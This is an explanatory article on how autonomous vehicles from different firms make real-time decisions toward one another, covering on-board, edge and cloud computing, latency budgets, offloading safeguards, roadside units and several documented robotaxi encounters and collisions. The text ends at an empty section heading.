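# Real-time decisions between AI systems of different firms: edge computing, coordination, safety and oversight

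## Where a machine's decision is made: on board, near by or in a distant data centre

Two driverless cars, one operated by Waymo (owned by Google's parent, Alphabet) and the other by Tesla, reach the same junction in Austin, Texas, at the same moment. The right action for each car depends on what the other does, because they will collide if both go and block the junction if both wait. Neither has a driver to wave the other through, the two firms built and trained their systems separately, and no single computer controls both. Similar situations arise between delivery robots, drones, satellites, airliners and automated trading programs from different makers, which have to react to one another faster than a person, and often faster than a distant data centre, could respond.

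What each machine can do in such a situation depends partly on where it computes its decision. Edge computing means computing on a device or close to it, at the "edge" of the network, instead of in a distant data centre. Iorga, Feldman and colleagues (2018) noted in *Fog Computing Conceptual Model*, a guide from the US standards institute NIST, that the field had not agreed on its terms. They used "edge" only for the layer of devices and their users, and "fog" for the computers between those devices and the cloud. The broader definition above covers both layers and suits vehicles well, because a car can use its own computer and one beside the road.

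The computer that works out what the Waymo car should do at the junction could be in one of three places. The first is the car itself, and a decision computed entirely on the car's own hardware is called an on-board decision. The second is a nearby network node, such as a roadside unit or a server at a mobile base station. IEEE's *Multi-access Edge Computing* describes the base-station version, which the European standards body ETSI has been standardising since 2014. Mobility Engineering's *Autonomy's Computing Edge* reported a trial of nearby computing that the carmaker Stellantis announced in 2021. Cameras and sensors at an intersection would send data to a local computer, which would warn pedestrians and two Jeeps of dangers that the cars' own sensors could not detect. The Jeeps' human drivers would see the warnings on a screen, and the roadside computer would not steer the cars. The third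 place is the cloud, meaning a data centre that may be hundreds of miles away but has far more computing power and a connection to the firm's whole fleet.

### One decision, step by step

Waymo has published a fairly detailed account of its system. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, captures the three-dimensional shape of the scene. Cameras capture colours, signs and traffic lights, and radar measures speeds and still works in heavy rain or fog. A custom chip cleans and combines the raw data before the main models use it.

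In the prediction step, the software identifies the other road users and forecasts what each will do, including whether the Tesla will pull out. It then plans by generating candidate trajectories, each a path with a speed at every point. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), a separate safety layer checks every trajectory against the limits of physics and traffic law, and intervenes if the path breaks a limit or risks a collision. In the last step, control, the car turns the accepted trajectory into steering, throttle and braking, and the cycle starts again with fresh sensor data.

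Waymo's *A look under our trunk* (2026) states that the driving system "operates entirely onboard" and processes decisions within milliseconds. Two computers normally share the work. Because the car has no human driver to take over, each can carry on alone if the other develops a fault.

Much of the work that makes those decisions good happens outside the car. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that the company trains "teacher" models too big to run in a vehicle, then uses them to train smaller "student" models that imitate them, a technique called distillation. The students go into the cars. Simulation and evaluation also take place off the road, and Waymo releases a new version of the driver only after it passes the company's safety review. The car carries detailed maps, which Waymo keeps current with a separate mapping system, so the on-board computer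 has more capacity to process whatever is new, such as a temporary stop sign. Matching cars with passengers involves the whole fleet, so it belongs on central servers. So does distributing software updates, although nearby servers can store a copy so that each car need not fetch it from far away. A car that gets stuck can ask a remote person for advice but keeps control of its driving.

The car's own software is also divided into fast and slow systems. Waymo uses a vision-language model, which interprets images and reasons about them in words, for rare scenes such as a vehicle on fire on an otherwise clear road. Waymo found such models too slow for real-time control and weak at spatial reasoning, so this one gives hints to the faster system and does not steer.

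### Why the car decides for itself

Delay is the best-known reason for computing on board, because advice from a data centre can arrive after the scene has changed. A car that needs the cloud to drive is also exposed to network outages, breakdowns at the remote site and sudden slowdowns. Parsa, Han and Choi (2026) therefore argued in *Can the Cloud Drive?* that regulators should require every such car to carry its own fallback.

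The volume of data is a less obvious obstacle. Parsa and colleagues modelled driverless cars in New York City that hand part of their computation to the cloud. A car that uploads compressed video, lidar and radar has to send 50 to 200 megabits per second continuously. If it does the first stage of vision itself and uploads the intermediate results, it needs to send only 10 to 25 megabits per second, and if it does most of the work itself, 1 to 5. All the cars within range of a base station share its upload capacity, which the model puts at about 700 megabits per second for 5G-Advanced, an upgraded form of 5G. One station could therefore serve 28 cars at 25 megabits each, or about 27 after allowing for interference. It could serve only seven cars that upload all their sensor data at 100 megabits each, and a busy junction could hold more than that. Josh Johnson of Akamai, a company that runs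 edge servers, cited estimates to Mobility Engineering of 25 gigabytes or more per vehicle per hour. Twenty-five gigabytes an hour is roughly 56 megabits per second, which is within the model's range for cars that upload all their sensor data. Johnson's company sells edge computing, so he has an interest in large numbers, but the two estimates roughly agree.

Privacy is another, weaker reason to make decisions on board. A car's cameras film everyone it passes, and that footage does not have to leave the car for an on-board decision. But firms also collect driving data for other purposes, so deciding on board does not by itself keep the recordings there. Waymo's automated evaluator, for example, reviews millions of miles of driving every week to find behaviour to improve.

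### What local decisions cost

The on-board computer has to be powerful enough for the hardest moment of the drive, so much of it sits idle the rest of the time. Parsa and colleagues estimate that a compact driving model needs about 85 trillion simple operations per second, while the newest kind, which combines vision, language and driving in one network, needs about 3,000 trillion. They price the hardware for the larger model at up to $8,500 per vehicle per year. A private car is parked for about 95% of the day, so many owners could share one pool of processors in a data centre at lower cost. The saving shrinks for a robotaxi that works most of the day. Even where the cloud is cheaper, the slower kind of remote planning they describe relies on an on-board controller for immediate reactions, so it can only supplement that controller.

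Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Adaptive Edge-Cloud Visual Reasoning for Communication-Efficient Autonomous Driving*, tested a division of labour between car and cloud in a driving simulator. A small vision-language model on board looked for hazards, and fixed software used its findings to decide whether the car should proceed, slow or stop. A larger model in the cloud could recommend a manoeuvre such as a lane change. The car's software discarded the recommendation if the cloud model had reported low confidence or the advice was too old, and it rejected a lane change if the next lane had too little room. Steering and emergency braking were always controlled on board.

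The researchers ran each version of the system 40 times, ten times in each of four scenes. The version that consulted the cloud when hazards appeared, with occasional routine checks, completed all 40 runs using 183 requests. A simpler version, which had no on-board vision-language model and requested advice from the cloud about every three seconds, also completed all 40 but used 399 requests. With no cloud at all, the car completed 30 runs and stopped in front of every roadwork closure, partly because the on-board system had only three possible responses and changing lanes was not one of them. The experiment therefore shows the limits of a small, cautious on-board system, and a better one might do more. Larger systems also have difficulty with roadworks. In June 2026 Waymo recalled 3,900 cars after some drove into closed construction zones on freeways, according to The Next Web's *Robotaxis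 are scaling faster than they can fix the problems*.

A car that decides alone also has a partial view. A parked lorry can hide the Tesla from the Waymo car's sensors, and even with a clear line of sight those sensors measure the Tesla's position and speed, not its plan. Moving the decisions to the cloud would not solve this, because each firm's data centre would hold only its own cars' plans and the two firms would still have no common authority over the junction. A roadside computer is the most likely place for a single system that observes both cars, but it could direct them only if both firms had agreed to follow its instructions.

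### Learned behaviour and fixed rules

How predictable each car is to the other depends on whether its behaviour follows fixed rules or is learned from data. In a system with fixed rules, a programmer writes the condition and the response. In the experiment by Ma and colleagues, for example, the emergency brake is fully applied whenever an obstacle is within 5 metres or a collision is 1.5 seconds away or less. Anyone who reads the rule can work out what the car will do. In a system that learns, engineers use large amounts of data to adjust a model's numerical parameters until its outputs are good enough, and no line of code specifies when the car will give way.

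Early driverless cars relied heavily on separate, hand-engineered components. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* describes the move away from them. The British firm Wayve trained one model for the entire driving task, and Tesla replaced its older code with a network that goes from sensor input to driving action. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, conceded that separate components had been much easier to debug, but said that human values had proved very hard to write into code. Waymo combines the two approaches, with a learned driver and a safety layer that enforces fixed limits, although the safety layer also uses learned methods.

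Waymo says it trains each new version of its software before putting it on the road, using simulation and records of past drives. Two cars meeting at a junction therefore do not learn from each other on the spot. Airliners must also avoid one another at speed, but their collision-avoidance computers apply fixed logic and do not learn at all. Their record is good evidence of what a shared procedure can achieve but poor evidence of how trained models behave.

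### Three ways to affect each other's decisions

The Waymo car and the Tesla can influence each other through their sensors alone, because each car's planner responds to the other's movements. If the Waymo car edges forward, the Tesla may hold back because its software predicts that the Waymo car will go. The Waymo car's software then detects a stationary Tesla and continues. Each forecast depends on behaviour that the other forecast helps shape. Waymo says that replaying recorded traffic is not enough for testing, because recorded vehicles do not react to what the car does, so it trains and tests its driver in simulations where the surrounding traffic responds.

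A shared protocol is a set of rules and message formats that separately built machines all follow when they meet. It may include V2X ("vehicle to everything"), which is radio messaging between vehicles or between vehicles and roadside equipment. The trade magazine DCD described vehicles that would broadcast their position, speed and direction ten times a second over a range of 300 metres. Such messages are far smaller than the video streams that cloud driving would require, and they could reveal a car hidden behind a lorry. The protocol also needs a priority rule, such as giving way to the vehicle on the right, because the messages alone would not settle who goes first.

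Negotiation goes further, because the machines exchange proposals and answers until they agree. The Tesla might offer to wait if the Waymo car clears the junction quickly, and the Waymo car might accept. This could produce better arrangements than a fixed priority rule, but it would require extra messages and trust that the other firm's machine will do what it promises. Waymo's published descriptions of its driver list cameras, lidar, radar and maps among its inputs, but not messages from other firms' cars, so for now it is realistic to assume that the cars at the Austin junction only watch each other.

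### How many driverless cars now share the streets

Texas keeps a public register of the vehicles that firms may operate there without a driver. On 17 November 2026 it listed 1,507 Tesla vehicles and 1,321 from Waymo, according to Teslarati's *Tesla's Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026), though a registered car is not necessarily carrying passengers. Quartz (2026) reported that the first counts, released in May, also included 317 vehicles from Avride, 47 from Nuro and 35 from Amazon's Zoox. The Texas Department of Public Safety's *Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists plans from 16 companies, including developers of driverless lorries, for how police and fire crews should deal with their vehicles.

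Tesla's robotaxis drove more miles than Waymo's in Austin for one week in October, but Waymo still drove about seven times as many nationally (Lambert, 2026, *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*). Waymo had about 4,000 vehicles, and by September it operated in 15 cities and gave more than half a million paid rides a week (UA.News, *Waymo aims for 20,000 robotaxis by end of 2027*). It gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone in September, according to state data reported by Hubbard (2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

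These are counts of vehicles, miles and rides, and none measures how often two firms' cars meet. Waymo's safety record is also indirect evidence. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) gives the company's figures for 271.3 million driverless miles up to the end of June 2026. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, and the company estimates that human drivers would have had about 404 over the same distance on the same streets. But almost every other vehicle at those intersections had a human driver, who could also brake, swerve or give way when the Waymo car misjudged the situation.

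## How much time a decision has

The time the Waymo car and the Tesla have to settle who goes first depends on their speeds and distances from the junction. The time budget of a decision is the time left until the last moment when acting would still help, minus the time the machine needs to sense, compute, communicate and act. For a car, that moment is usually the latest point at which full braking would still stop it short of the danger. Acting takes time because brakes and steering respond slightly after the computer's command. If the budget is negative, even a correct decision comes too late.

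### From delay to distance

A car at 50 km/h covers 13.9 metres every second. Its braking distance is v²/2a, where v is its speed and a its deceleration. If it brakes hard, at 7 m/s², that is 13.9² ÷ 14, or about 13.8 metres. The car keeps its full speed until the brakes act, so every 100 milliseconds (ms) of delay adds about 1.4 metres. If the danger is 25 metres ahead, the car must start braking within 11.2 metres, which it covers in 0.8 seconds. Sensing, computing, communicating and acting must all fit into that time.

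The table gives the result for three total delays, and for an obstacle that blocks the road 20 metres ahead.

| Total delay | Distance covered before braking | Total stopping distance | Obstacle 20 m ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 1.4 m | 15.2 m | The car stops 4.8 m short |
| 0.5 s | 6.9 m | 20.7 m | The car hits it at about 11 km/h |
| 1.5 s | 20.8 m | 34.6 m | The car hits it at 50 km/h, before the brakes act |

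Two cars that approach each other head-on in a narrow street need room for both to stop. At 50 km/h each, braking alone takes 27.6 metres, and every 0.1 seconds of delay in both cars adds 2.8 metres. With delays of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.5 seconds in both cars, the total is about 30, 41 and 69 metres. If a Waymo car responds in 0.1 seconds and a Tesla in 0.5, they need 36 metres, and Waymo cannot shorten the part of that distance the Tesla needs.

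At a crossroads only one of the cars has to stop, but waiting to see what the other car does also uses up the time available to decide. If each car takes 0.3 seconds to respond to the other, 0.6 seconds pass between the Waymo car's first move and its adjustment to the Tesla's response. Each car travels 8.3 metres in that time.

### Delays inside the car

Many driving systems plan ten times a second, which gives each cycle 100 ms. *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested the effect of delay by adding it artificially to driving models in simulation. With up to 100 ms of added delay, the models completed at least 92% of their routes. At 150 ms collisions rose sharply, and at 200 ms the cars crashed on 83 to 100% of routes. The extra stopping distance alone would not predict such a sudden change, since a car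 at 50 km/h travels only 1.4 metres in 100 ms. A likely explanation is that each late steering correction suits a position the car has already left, and the error recurs in every cycle.

Some recent models meet the 100 ms limit on a real vehicle. The model in *AUGUstus* (2026) produces a trajectory in 83 ms. It can also explain its choice in writing, but a typical explanation took about 4.5 seconds on a data-centre chip, and a car at 50 km/h travels 62 metres in that time. The researchers therefore switched explanations off for fast driving.

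Models that reason in words before they act have the same difficulty. *FlashDrive* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) started from an open model that needed 717 ms per decision on one powerful graphics processor. About 272 ms of that was time the model took to generate roughly 16 word fragments of reasoning, one at a time. *FlashDrive* drafted several fragments at once with a small helper model, reused the processing of video frames from the previous cycle, and skipped half the steps that refine the trajectory. Together with faster low-level code and lower numerical precision, these changes cut the delay to 151 ms with almost no loss of accuracy. *AutoMoT* (2026) runs the slow reasoning in the background while the fast part of the model reuses its latest result, which cut the delay per action from 117 ms to 37 ms. The paper also lists earlier models that took from 0.4 to more than 10 seconds.

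### Delays to a nearby server and to the cloud

A remote computer may be faster than the one in the car, but sending the data there and back takes time. *Teleoperating Autonomous Vehicles over Commercial 5G Networks* (Fezeu, Carpenter and colleagues, 2025) reports measurements of this delay from a research car in Minneapolis. For *Evaluating 5G-connected IoT for Power Line Temperature Prediction* (Sharma, Akselsen and colleagues, 2026), a stationary modem in Norway sent small sensor readings. *Latency Components in 5G for Edge Application Discovery and Proximity Services* (Rico, 2026) compiles older measurements. For *Directives for Function Offloading in 5G Networks* (Dettinger, Weiß and colleagues, 2025), a car sent camera-sized images of about 220 kilobytes for object recognition while driving an 8.8 km route in southern Germany. *Stochastic End-to-End Latency Modeling of the IoT-Edge-Cloud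 Continuum* (2026) presents a mathematical model and reports no measurements of its own.

| Source | What travelled | Nearby server | Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fezeu and colleagues | Test messages from a car | 37 ms | – |
| Sharma and colleagues | Small sensor readings | 45 ms | 48 ms (Norway), 78 ms (Sweden) |
| Rico | Test messages (compiled) | 17 ms | 43 ms |
| *Stochastic End-to-End Latency Modeling* | Modelled traffic, 1 megabit per second | 6 ms on average, 19 ms for the slowest 1 in 100 | 40 ms on average, 76 ms for the slowest 1 in 100 |
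| Dettinger and colleagues | Images from a moving car | 150–170 ms (median, transmission only) | 240–310 ms (median, transmission only) |

Small messages take tens of milliseconds to send, and images take hundreds. In the German test, computing on modest servers added about 150 to 250 ms, and the round trip ranged from 200 ms to around 3 seconds. Better servers would shorten only the computing time. Fewer than one packet in a thousand was lost, so the problem was late data.

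Delay depends more on the network route than on physical distance. In Germany, the server in Frankfurt, 137 km away, was faster than the one in Mannheim, 75 km away, probably because Frankfurt is a major internet exchange. In Norway, the nearby server was only 3 ms faster than the closest cloud region. At a remote site with weak 4G coverage, every cloud region took about 660 ms, regardless of distance.

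Two firms' cars may also use different mobile operators. According to the model in *Direct-V2X Support with 5G Network-based Communications* (2026), a distant exchange point between two operators adds 13 ms on average but 99 ms in the slowest 1 case in 10,000. A local exchange point adds 0.3 ms on average and 1.5 ms in the slowest cases. Direct radio to a roadside unit avoids the mobile network. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) reports a delay of about 2 to 3 ms for direct radio on an Italian test site, against 18 to 20 ms for 5G. Reaching a remote human takes much longer, since video there took 150 to 160 ms to get from the camera to a screen, before any network delay.

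### Why the slowest answers matter most

A car that plans ten times a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour. If it meets its deadline 99% of the time, it misses about one decision every ten seconds. At 99.9% it misses one every 100 seconds, and at 99.999% one in nearly three hours. At that last rate, a fleet the size of Waymo's, about 4,000 cars, would still make some 1,440 late decisions an hour if every car were driving. A system can therefore be fast on average and still make some decisions dangerously late.

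Engineers disagree on what share of answers must arrive in time. *MLPerf Automotive* (2025), a benchmark for car computers, uses the 99.9th percentile (the delay that 999 answers in 1,000 stay under) for safety-critical tasks, partly because a stricter test would take too long to run. Parsa and colleagues require 99.999% of cloud answers to arrive in time. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz, 2026) considers the 99th percentile enough for its tests, because the next planning cycle starts 0.1 seconds after a missed one and will very probably be on time.

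That argument works if late answers are independent of one another, but on a mobile network they often are not. When a moving phone switches from one cell to the next, data queues up. *TARMM* (2026) measured queueing delays that stayed below 20 ms on a steady connection and rose above 200 ms during the switch, long enough to affect several planning cycles. *Measurement-Driven O-RAN Diagnostics with Tail Latency and Scheduler Indicators* (2026) found stalls of several seconds on a 5G modem only 6 metres from the transmitter. A vehicle moving at 50 km/h travels about 28 metres during a two-second stall.

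Network delays also tend to be longest at crowded junctions, where cars meet each other most often. In the model by Parsa and colleagues, the 99.999th-percentile delay hardly changes as the first cars join a cell, then climbs steeply as the cell fills up.

On-board computers also have occasional long delays, because driving software shares its chip with other tasks. *Isolation-aware Scheduling Framework for DNN-based End-to-End Autonomous Driving System on Tile-based Accelerators* (2026) reports that, under one scheduling method, the 99th-percentile delay of driving tasks fell from 130 ms to 30 ms as more of the chip's processing blocks became available. A carmaker can buy more processing capacity, but it cannot control congestion on a public network. Still, no design prevents every late answer. *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026)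 argues that planning for the worst possible delay is too pessimistic and planning for the average is unsafe. Designers should instead limit the probability of a late answer and provide a fail-safe, such as an automatic safe stop, for when one occurs.

### Sending part of the work away

In partial offloading, the car does some of the driving computation and a remote computer does the rest. Parsa and colleagues work out how much of a 100 ms cycle this leaves for the network. Sensing takes 5 ms, the first stage of vision on board takes 5 to 8 ms, and final checks and the command to the brakes take 3 ms. The remote computer needs about 1 ms for a compact driving model, 58 ms for one that also handles language, and 145 ms for the largest kind, which combines vision, language and driving. The compact model leaves more than 80 ms for the network and any queue, and the middle one leaves less than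 30 ms. The largest model's computation alone takes longer than the whole cycle.

They expect the largest kind to fit in 2027 at the earliest, although simplified arithmetic or faster output generation could bring that forward. The slower kind of remote planning has 300 ms, but it only supplements an on-board controller, which must still react within 100 ms.

*Multi-Staged Framework for Safety Analysis of Offloaded Services* (Dehler, Schumann and colleagues, 2026) sets out which tasks a car can offload and how to check the answers. The car can offload tracking other road users over time, building a model of the surroundings, and planning a trajectory. Object detection stays on board because offloading it would mean uploading raw sensor data. Control of the steering, throttle and brakes also stays on board. The surroundings model and the planner share memory, so they have to run on the same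 machine. The car can therefore offload tracking alone, the other two together, or all three.

The car uses two timers to detect late results. One allows at most 50 ms between the server producing a result and the car receiving it. The other allows at most 100 ms between results, so it also catches a server that stops sending them. If either limit is exceeded, the car stops offloading that task and restarts its own version.

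An answer can also arrive on time and be wrong, for example because an attacker has altered it. Five further checks deal with that possibility:

1. The car compares the tracked objects it receives with what its own sensors detect. An average mismatch of 0.2 metres or more points to objects that do not exist.
2. It compares the planned trajectory with its map. A point more than 0.3 metres from the expected path must at least lie within the road's boundaries.
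3. It tests the trajectory for collisions with the tracked objects, over the distance it covers in 1.8 seconds, and assumes that each object keeps its present speed and direction.
4. If it has no trustworthy tracks, it tests the trajectory against the raw detections. These carry no speeds, so the car treats every object as stationary and looks ahead as far as its emergency braking distance, v²/2a, or more if it is following another vehicle.
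5. As a last test, it lays the trajectory over a grid of the road in which each cell is free or occupied.

Any failure makes the car drop all remote services, restart the local ones and wait ten seconds before it tries again.

The team tested this in simulation with three kinds of attack: a wrong map, empty lists of tracked objects and lists full of nonexistent objects. With only the timers, the car accepted the false data and failed repeatedly. With the five checks, it stopped offloading before any attack caused a failure. The timers and checks together used 2.3% of one processor core, compared with about 43% for the three tasks they allowed the car to offload.

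These results come from attacks that the same team designed. The checks are weakest where two cars meet. The fourth and fifth checks treat a crossing Tesla as if it were parked. The third moves the Tesla forward at constant speed, so it cannot represent a car that brakes or accelerates in response. The fallback assumes that the on-board software can handle every situation alone, so offloading saves energy but the car still has to carry all the hardware.

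In the follow-up study, Dehler and colleagues based the decision to offload planning on the traffic around the car. They placed a simulated object in front of the car 500 times and timed its response. The 99th-percentile delay was 319 ms with local planning and 450 ms with remote planning. At 50 km/h, the car travels 1.8 metres in the extra time. If the gaps to other vehicles are safe at the slower response, the car may offload. If they are safe only with local planning plus the 54 ms needed to switch back, the car keeps offloading but starts its own planner at a low rate, ready to take over. If they are smaller still, it switches to local planning and brakes or steers away.

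The car did this on real roads in Ulm, over a dedicated 5G network, in eight drives with an artificial delay of 0.3 seconds added to the response times. It avoided an unnecessary switch seven times. The situation became dangerous ten times, four of them too suddenly for the preparatory stage. Simulated junctions left much less time for offloading than two-lane roads, so the method helps least where two firms' cars are most likely to meet.

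### Seeing round a corner

Information from outside a car can sometimes give it more time to decide. Suppose a parked lorry hides the Tesla until the Waymo car is 12 metres from the point where their paths cross. Braking alone takes 13.8 metres at 50 km/h, so even an instant on-board decision would come too late. A roadside unit with a clear view could report the Tesla when the Waymo car is still 40 metres away. The Waymo car would then have 1.9 seconds to start braking, so it could still stop in time if the report took half a second to arrive.

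Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Roadside Units Enhance Intersection Safety?*, tested a roadside computer with its own lidar at a blind junction on a Tokyo campus. The roadside computer took over driving when a car came within 25 metres and the radio link was working. The car drove itself before that and after the junction. Sensing took 28.8 ms, the radio message 8.5 ms, the decision 42 ms and the car's physical response about 100 ms. In the roughly 180 ms this takes in total, a car at 50 km/h travels 2.5 metres, including 12 centimetres during the radio message. The budget by Parsa and colleagues allows only 3 ms for acting because it ends when the computer sends the command, so it leaves out most of the physical response.

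The roadside system stopped the car 8.5 metres from a pedestrian, compared with 3.2 metres when the cars planned for themselves. The cars received the roadside lidar's data on the pedestrian in both versions, so the difference measures the benefit of central control but not of the extra view. A single research team ran the trial with one real car and one simulated car. At 50 km/h a car crosses the 25 metres in 1.8 seconds, which leaves little time to hand over control if the link is slow to connect.

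Most of the evidence on the roadside view itself comes from simulation. In *CarlaNCAP* (2025), several roadside units working together prevented up to about 95% of collisions in one scenario with a cyclist. In scenarios where the car was turning, most single units prevented between 0 and 25% of collisions because their cameras pointed the wrong way, while the car's own sensors prevented 33%. The benefit depends heavily on camera placement.

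Simple warnings need less trust than remote control and already work on streets. *Know What, Know Why* (2025) describes a demonstration on a public street in Beijing in which a roadside camera detected a pedestrian hidden by parked cars and a roadside radio alerted approaching vehicles. *Edge-AI Perception Node for Cooperative Road-Safety Enforcement and Connected-Vehicle Integration* (2026) measured each step of a similar chain. The median delays from camera image to roadside radio or vehicle add up to 55 ms, and the 95th-percentile delays add up to 85 ms.

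*A Real-Time Bike-Pedestrian Safety System with Wide-Angle Perception and Evaluation Testbed* (2026) calculated how much time such a warning gives a person in 19 simulated encounters between cyclists and pedestrians. The average was 3.3 seconds, and in 18 encounters the person had more than the 0.84 seconds that an attentive pedestrian needs to react. In the remaining encounter, a cyclist swerved at close range and the warning came at the moment of closest approach. The calculation assumes a camera with no delay, so real warnings would come somewhat later.

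### Must safety-critical decisions be local?

Some engineers treat local computing as a firm rule. In earlier work, Dettinger and colleagues ruled out cloud offloading for any function with an official automotive safety rating. The usual argument for such a rule has several premises, some stronger than others.

Remote answers are too slow for images sent over public 5G and for an obstacle 15 metres ahead, but they are fast enough for a small warning message about a car 40 metres away.

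Another premise is that nobody can guarantee how long a network's slowest answers will take. This is the strongest one, because cell switches, network stalls and crowded junctions are outside the carmaker's control. It rules out relying on the network for emergency braking, but not using remote information that the car can do without.

The rule also assumes that the car's own computer is good enough, which is not always true. *Efficient Block-Layer Parallel Inference for Vision-Language-Action on Hybrid Architectures* (2026) describes a driving model that could not run on a real vehicle, because the graphics processor had too little memory, until the researchers moved part of the load to the car's main processor. *Managing Bandwidth* (2024) argues that such shortages will get worse, since cars stay on the road for more than a decade while models keep growing. It notes that cloud hardware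 runs more accurate models, which detect obstacles farther away, and proposes using them only in ways that improve on what the car could do alone.

The last assumption is that the car's own sensors provide the information the decision needs, and a parked lorry is enough to defeat it.

A narrower rule does hold up, namely that the car must always be able to stop using its own sensors and computer, which limits its speed. With a 12-metre view past the lorry and a 0.1-second delay, a car can stop in time from about 44 km/h but not from 50. If it approaches at 50 because a roadside unit has reported a clear road, a false report could cause a crash even though the car controls its own brakes. A car that uses roadside warnings only to slow down earlier avoids this risk, but it can't save time by driving faster past a blind corner.

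## What counts as an encounter between AI systems

The Waymo car and the Tesla that reach the Austin junction together are in an encounter, a situation in which the right action for each of two machines depends on what the other does. Each car can still carry out only certain actions in the time left. For each action the Tesla might take, the Waymo car has a best reply, the action with the best result by its own criteria, such as avoiding a collision and then finishing the trip. The Waymo car depends on the Tesla if its best reply differs between at least two of the Tesla's possible actions. The two are in an encounter if each depends on the other in this way.

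The junction passes this test, because each car should go only if the other waits. A car passing a parked van is not in an encounter, because the van will stay where it is whatever the car does. An encounter can also end before the cars meet. A car travelling at 50 km/h cannot stop within 10 metres, so if it is that close to the crossing point and cannot steer away, only the other car still has a choice.

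Under this definition, an encounter can happen without a collision and between machines from the same firm. Neither machine has to recognise the other as a decision-maker, so a car can be in an encounter with a machine that its software classes as a plain object. For the encounter to be between AI systems, software must be making the decisions on both sides, which outsiders often cannot check. A Tesla on a Texas street may be a robotaxi with no driver, or a private car whose owner is supervising a driver-assistance system. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, puts the two in separate categories, but according to its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, companies have sometimes filed crashes under the wrong one.

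### A car and a delivery robot

On the evening of 27 December 2024, a Waymo car turning right in West Hollywood, California, hit a pavement delivery robot made by another firm, Serve Robotics. According to Waymo's account to NHTSA, copied in *Report 30270-9560* on Platform Aeronaut, a website that tracks robotaxis, the car had a green light and its turn signal on. The robot was in the crosswalk against a red hand signal and stopped in the leftmost lane. The car began turning into the rightmost lane, the robot set off again, and the front of the car touched it at 4 mph (about 6 km/h).

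This met the definition of an encounter. The car's best action was to complete the turn if the robot stayed put and to wait if the robot moved on, and the robot's best action depended on the car in the same way.

A Waymo spokesperson told TechCrunch that the car's software had correctly identified the robot as an inanimate object (*A Waymo robotaxi and a Serve delivery robot collided in Los Angeles*, 2024). The car braked hard before the contact. Waymo also said that its cars take more care around pedestrians. A pedestrian who pauses on a crosswalk will probably walk on, but most inanimate objects will not, so it matters whether the software expected the robot to move again. Waymo has not said publicly whether it did. A car braking at 7 m/s² needs only 23 centimetres to stop from 4 mph, so braking about an eighth of a second earlier would probably have prevented the collision.

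Less is known about the robot. Serve said that a remote supervisor had control of it, which was the company's normal practice at road crossings. The company did not say whether the supervisor was steering or only watching and approving, so either the supervisor or the robot's software may have decided to set off again. If the supervisor decided, the Waymo car encountered a human decision carried out by a robot.

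The accounts also conflict. Waymo told NHTSA that both machines were damaged, while TechCrunch reported that neither was. Waymo also told NHTSA that the robot stopped in the leftmost lane, but a Waymo spokesperson said it paused at the kerb. The video TechCrunch described begins with the robot already crossing and does not settle whether it ignored a signal, so Waymo is the only source for the claim that the signal showed a red hand.

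### Two cars with the same software

Two Waymo cars also hit each other in a car park at Phoenix airport on 30 July 2025, reportedly with no passengers, according to Juurikas (2025), in *Waymo crashes into a Waymo in a Phoenix parking lot*. According to Waymo's filing, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-11424*, one car reversed out of its space and stopped, ready to drive forward and to the left. The car in the next space on the left then started to reverse. While it was still reversing, the first car drove forward and hit its right side at 5 mph. Both cars were driving themselves, and tow trucks took both away.

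This is the clearest encounter among the street cases, because software was making the decisions on both sides and each car could have avoided the collision by waiting. The filing describes how the cars moved but not what either one detected or predicted. They may have collided because each predicted that the other would stay still or give way. Running the same software would not have prevented that, since the cars had different views of the scene and may not have had access to each other's plans.

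In a similar case in San Francisco on 6 December 2025, two empty Waymo cars touched at low speed during a multi-point turn on a congested dead-end street, Waymo told California Insider (*Waymo Vehicle ‘Standoff’ in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness*). Its staff later drove them back to the depot manually. ABC30's *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco* (2025) reported that a third Waymo car, coming the other way, appeared to stop when it sensed the other two. The third car was simply blocked, although people called the scene a stand-off. The first two cars stayed where they were until staff arrived, so nothing the third car did would have changed their best action.

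### Encounters without a crash

The best-known case between two firms' cars is a near miss in Austin. *Tesla Driverless Robotaxi Avoids Collision With Waymo As Autonomous Rivals Cross Paths* (Shaikh, 2026) describes a video of it that a passenger in a driverless Tesla posted on 9 February 2026. A Waymo car turned onto the road and appeared to cross the yellow lines, and the oncoming Tesla swerved. If the Tesla had held its course, the Waymo car would have had to brake or straighten up, so this was probably an encounter even though only the Tesla takes evasive action in the video.

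The evidence is thin. The passenger, an influencer who posts under the name Tsla Chan, wrote that the Tesla had detected the Waymo car early, but that is an impression from the back of the car, not data from its computer. Waymo had not commented when Shaikh's article appeared. It is unknown how close the cars came, whether the Waymo car was already correcting its path, or whether it had reacted to the Tesla at all.

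In October 2026 pedestrians filmed a Zoox, a Waymo and a Tesla Cybercab (a two-seat robotaxi) facing one another, with none of them getting through. The only account is Herger's short blog post *First Robotaxi Triell* (2026), which mentions no crash but does not give the place, the cause or how the cars got out. When three machines meet, the definition applies to each pair. If every car was waiting for another to move, all three were in encounters. Such deadlocks can arise when each car's software defaults to waiting. But if one car had broken down, it was an obstacle like the parked van. Herger argues that firms trained these cars to cope with erratic people, and that robotaxis are erratic in a different way. That may be true, but one video is not enough to establish it.

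### A collision without an encounter

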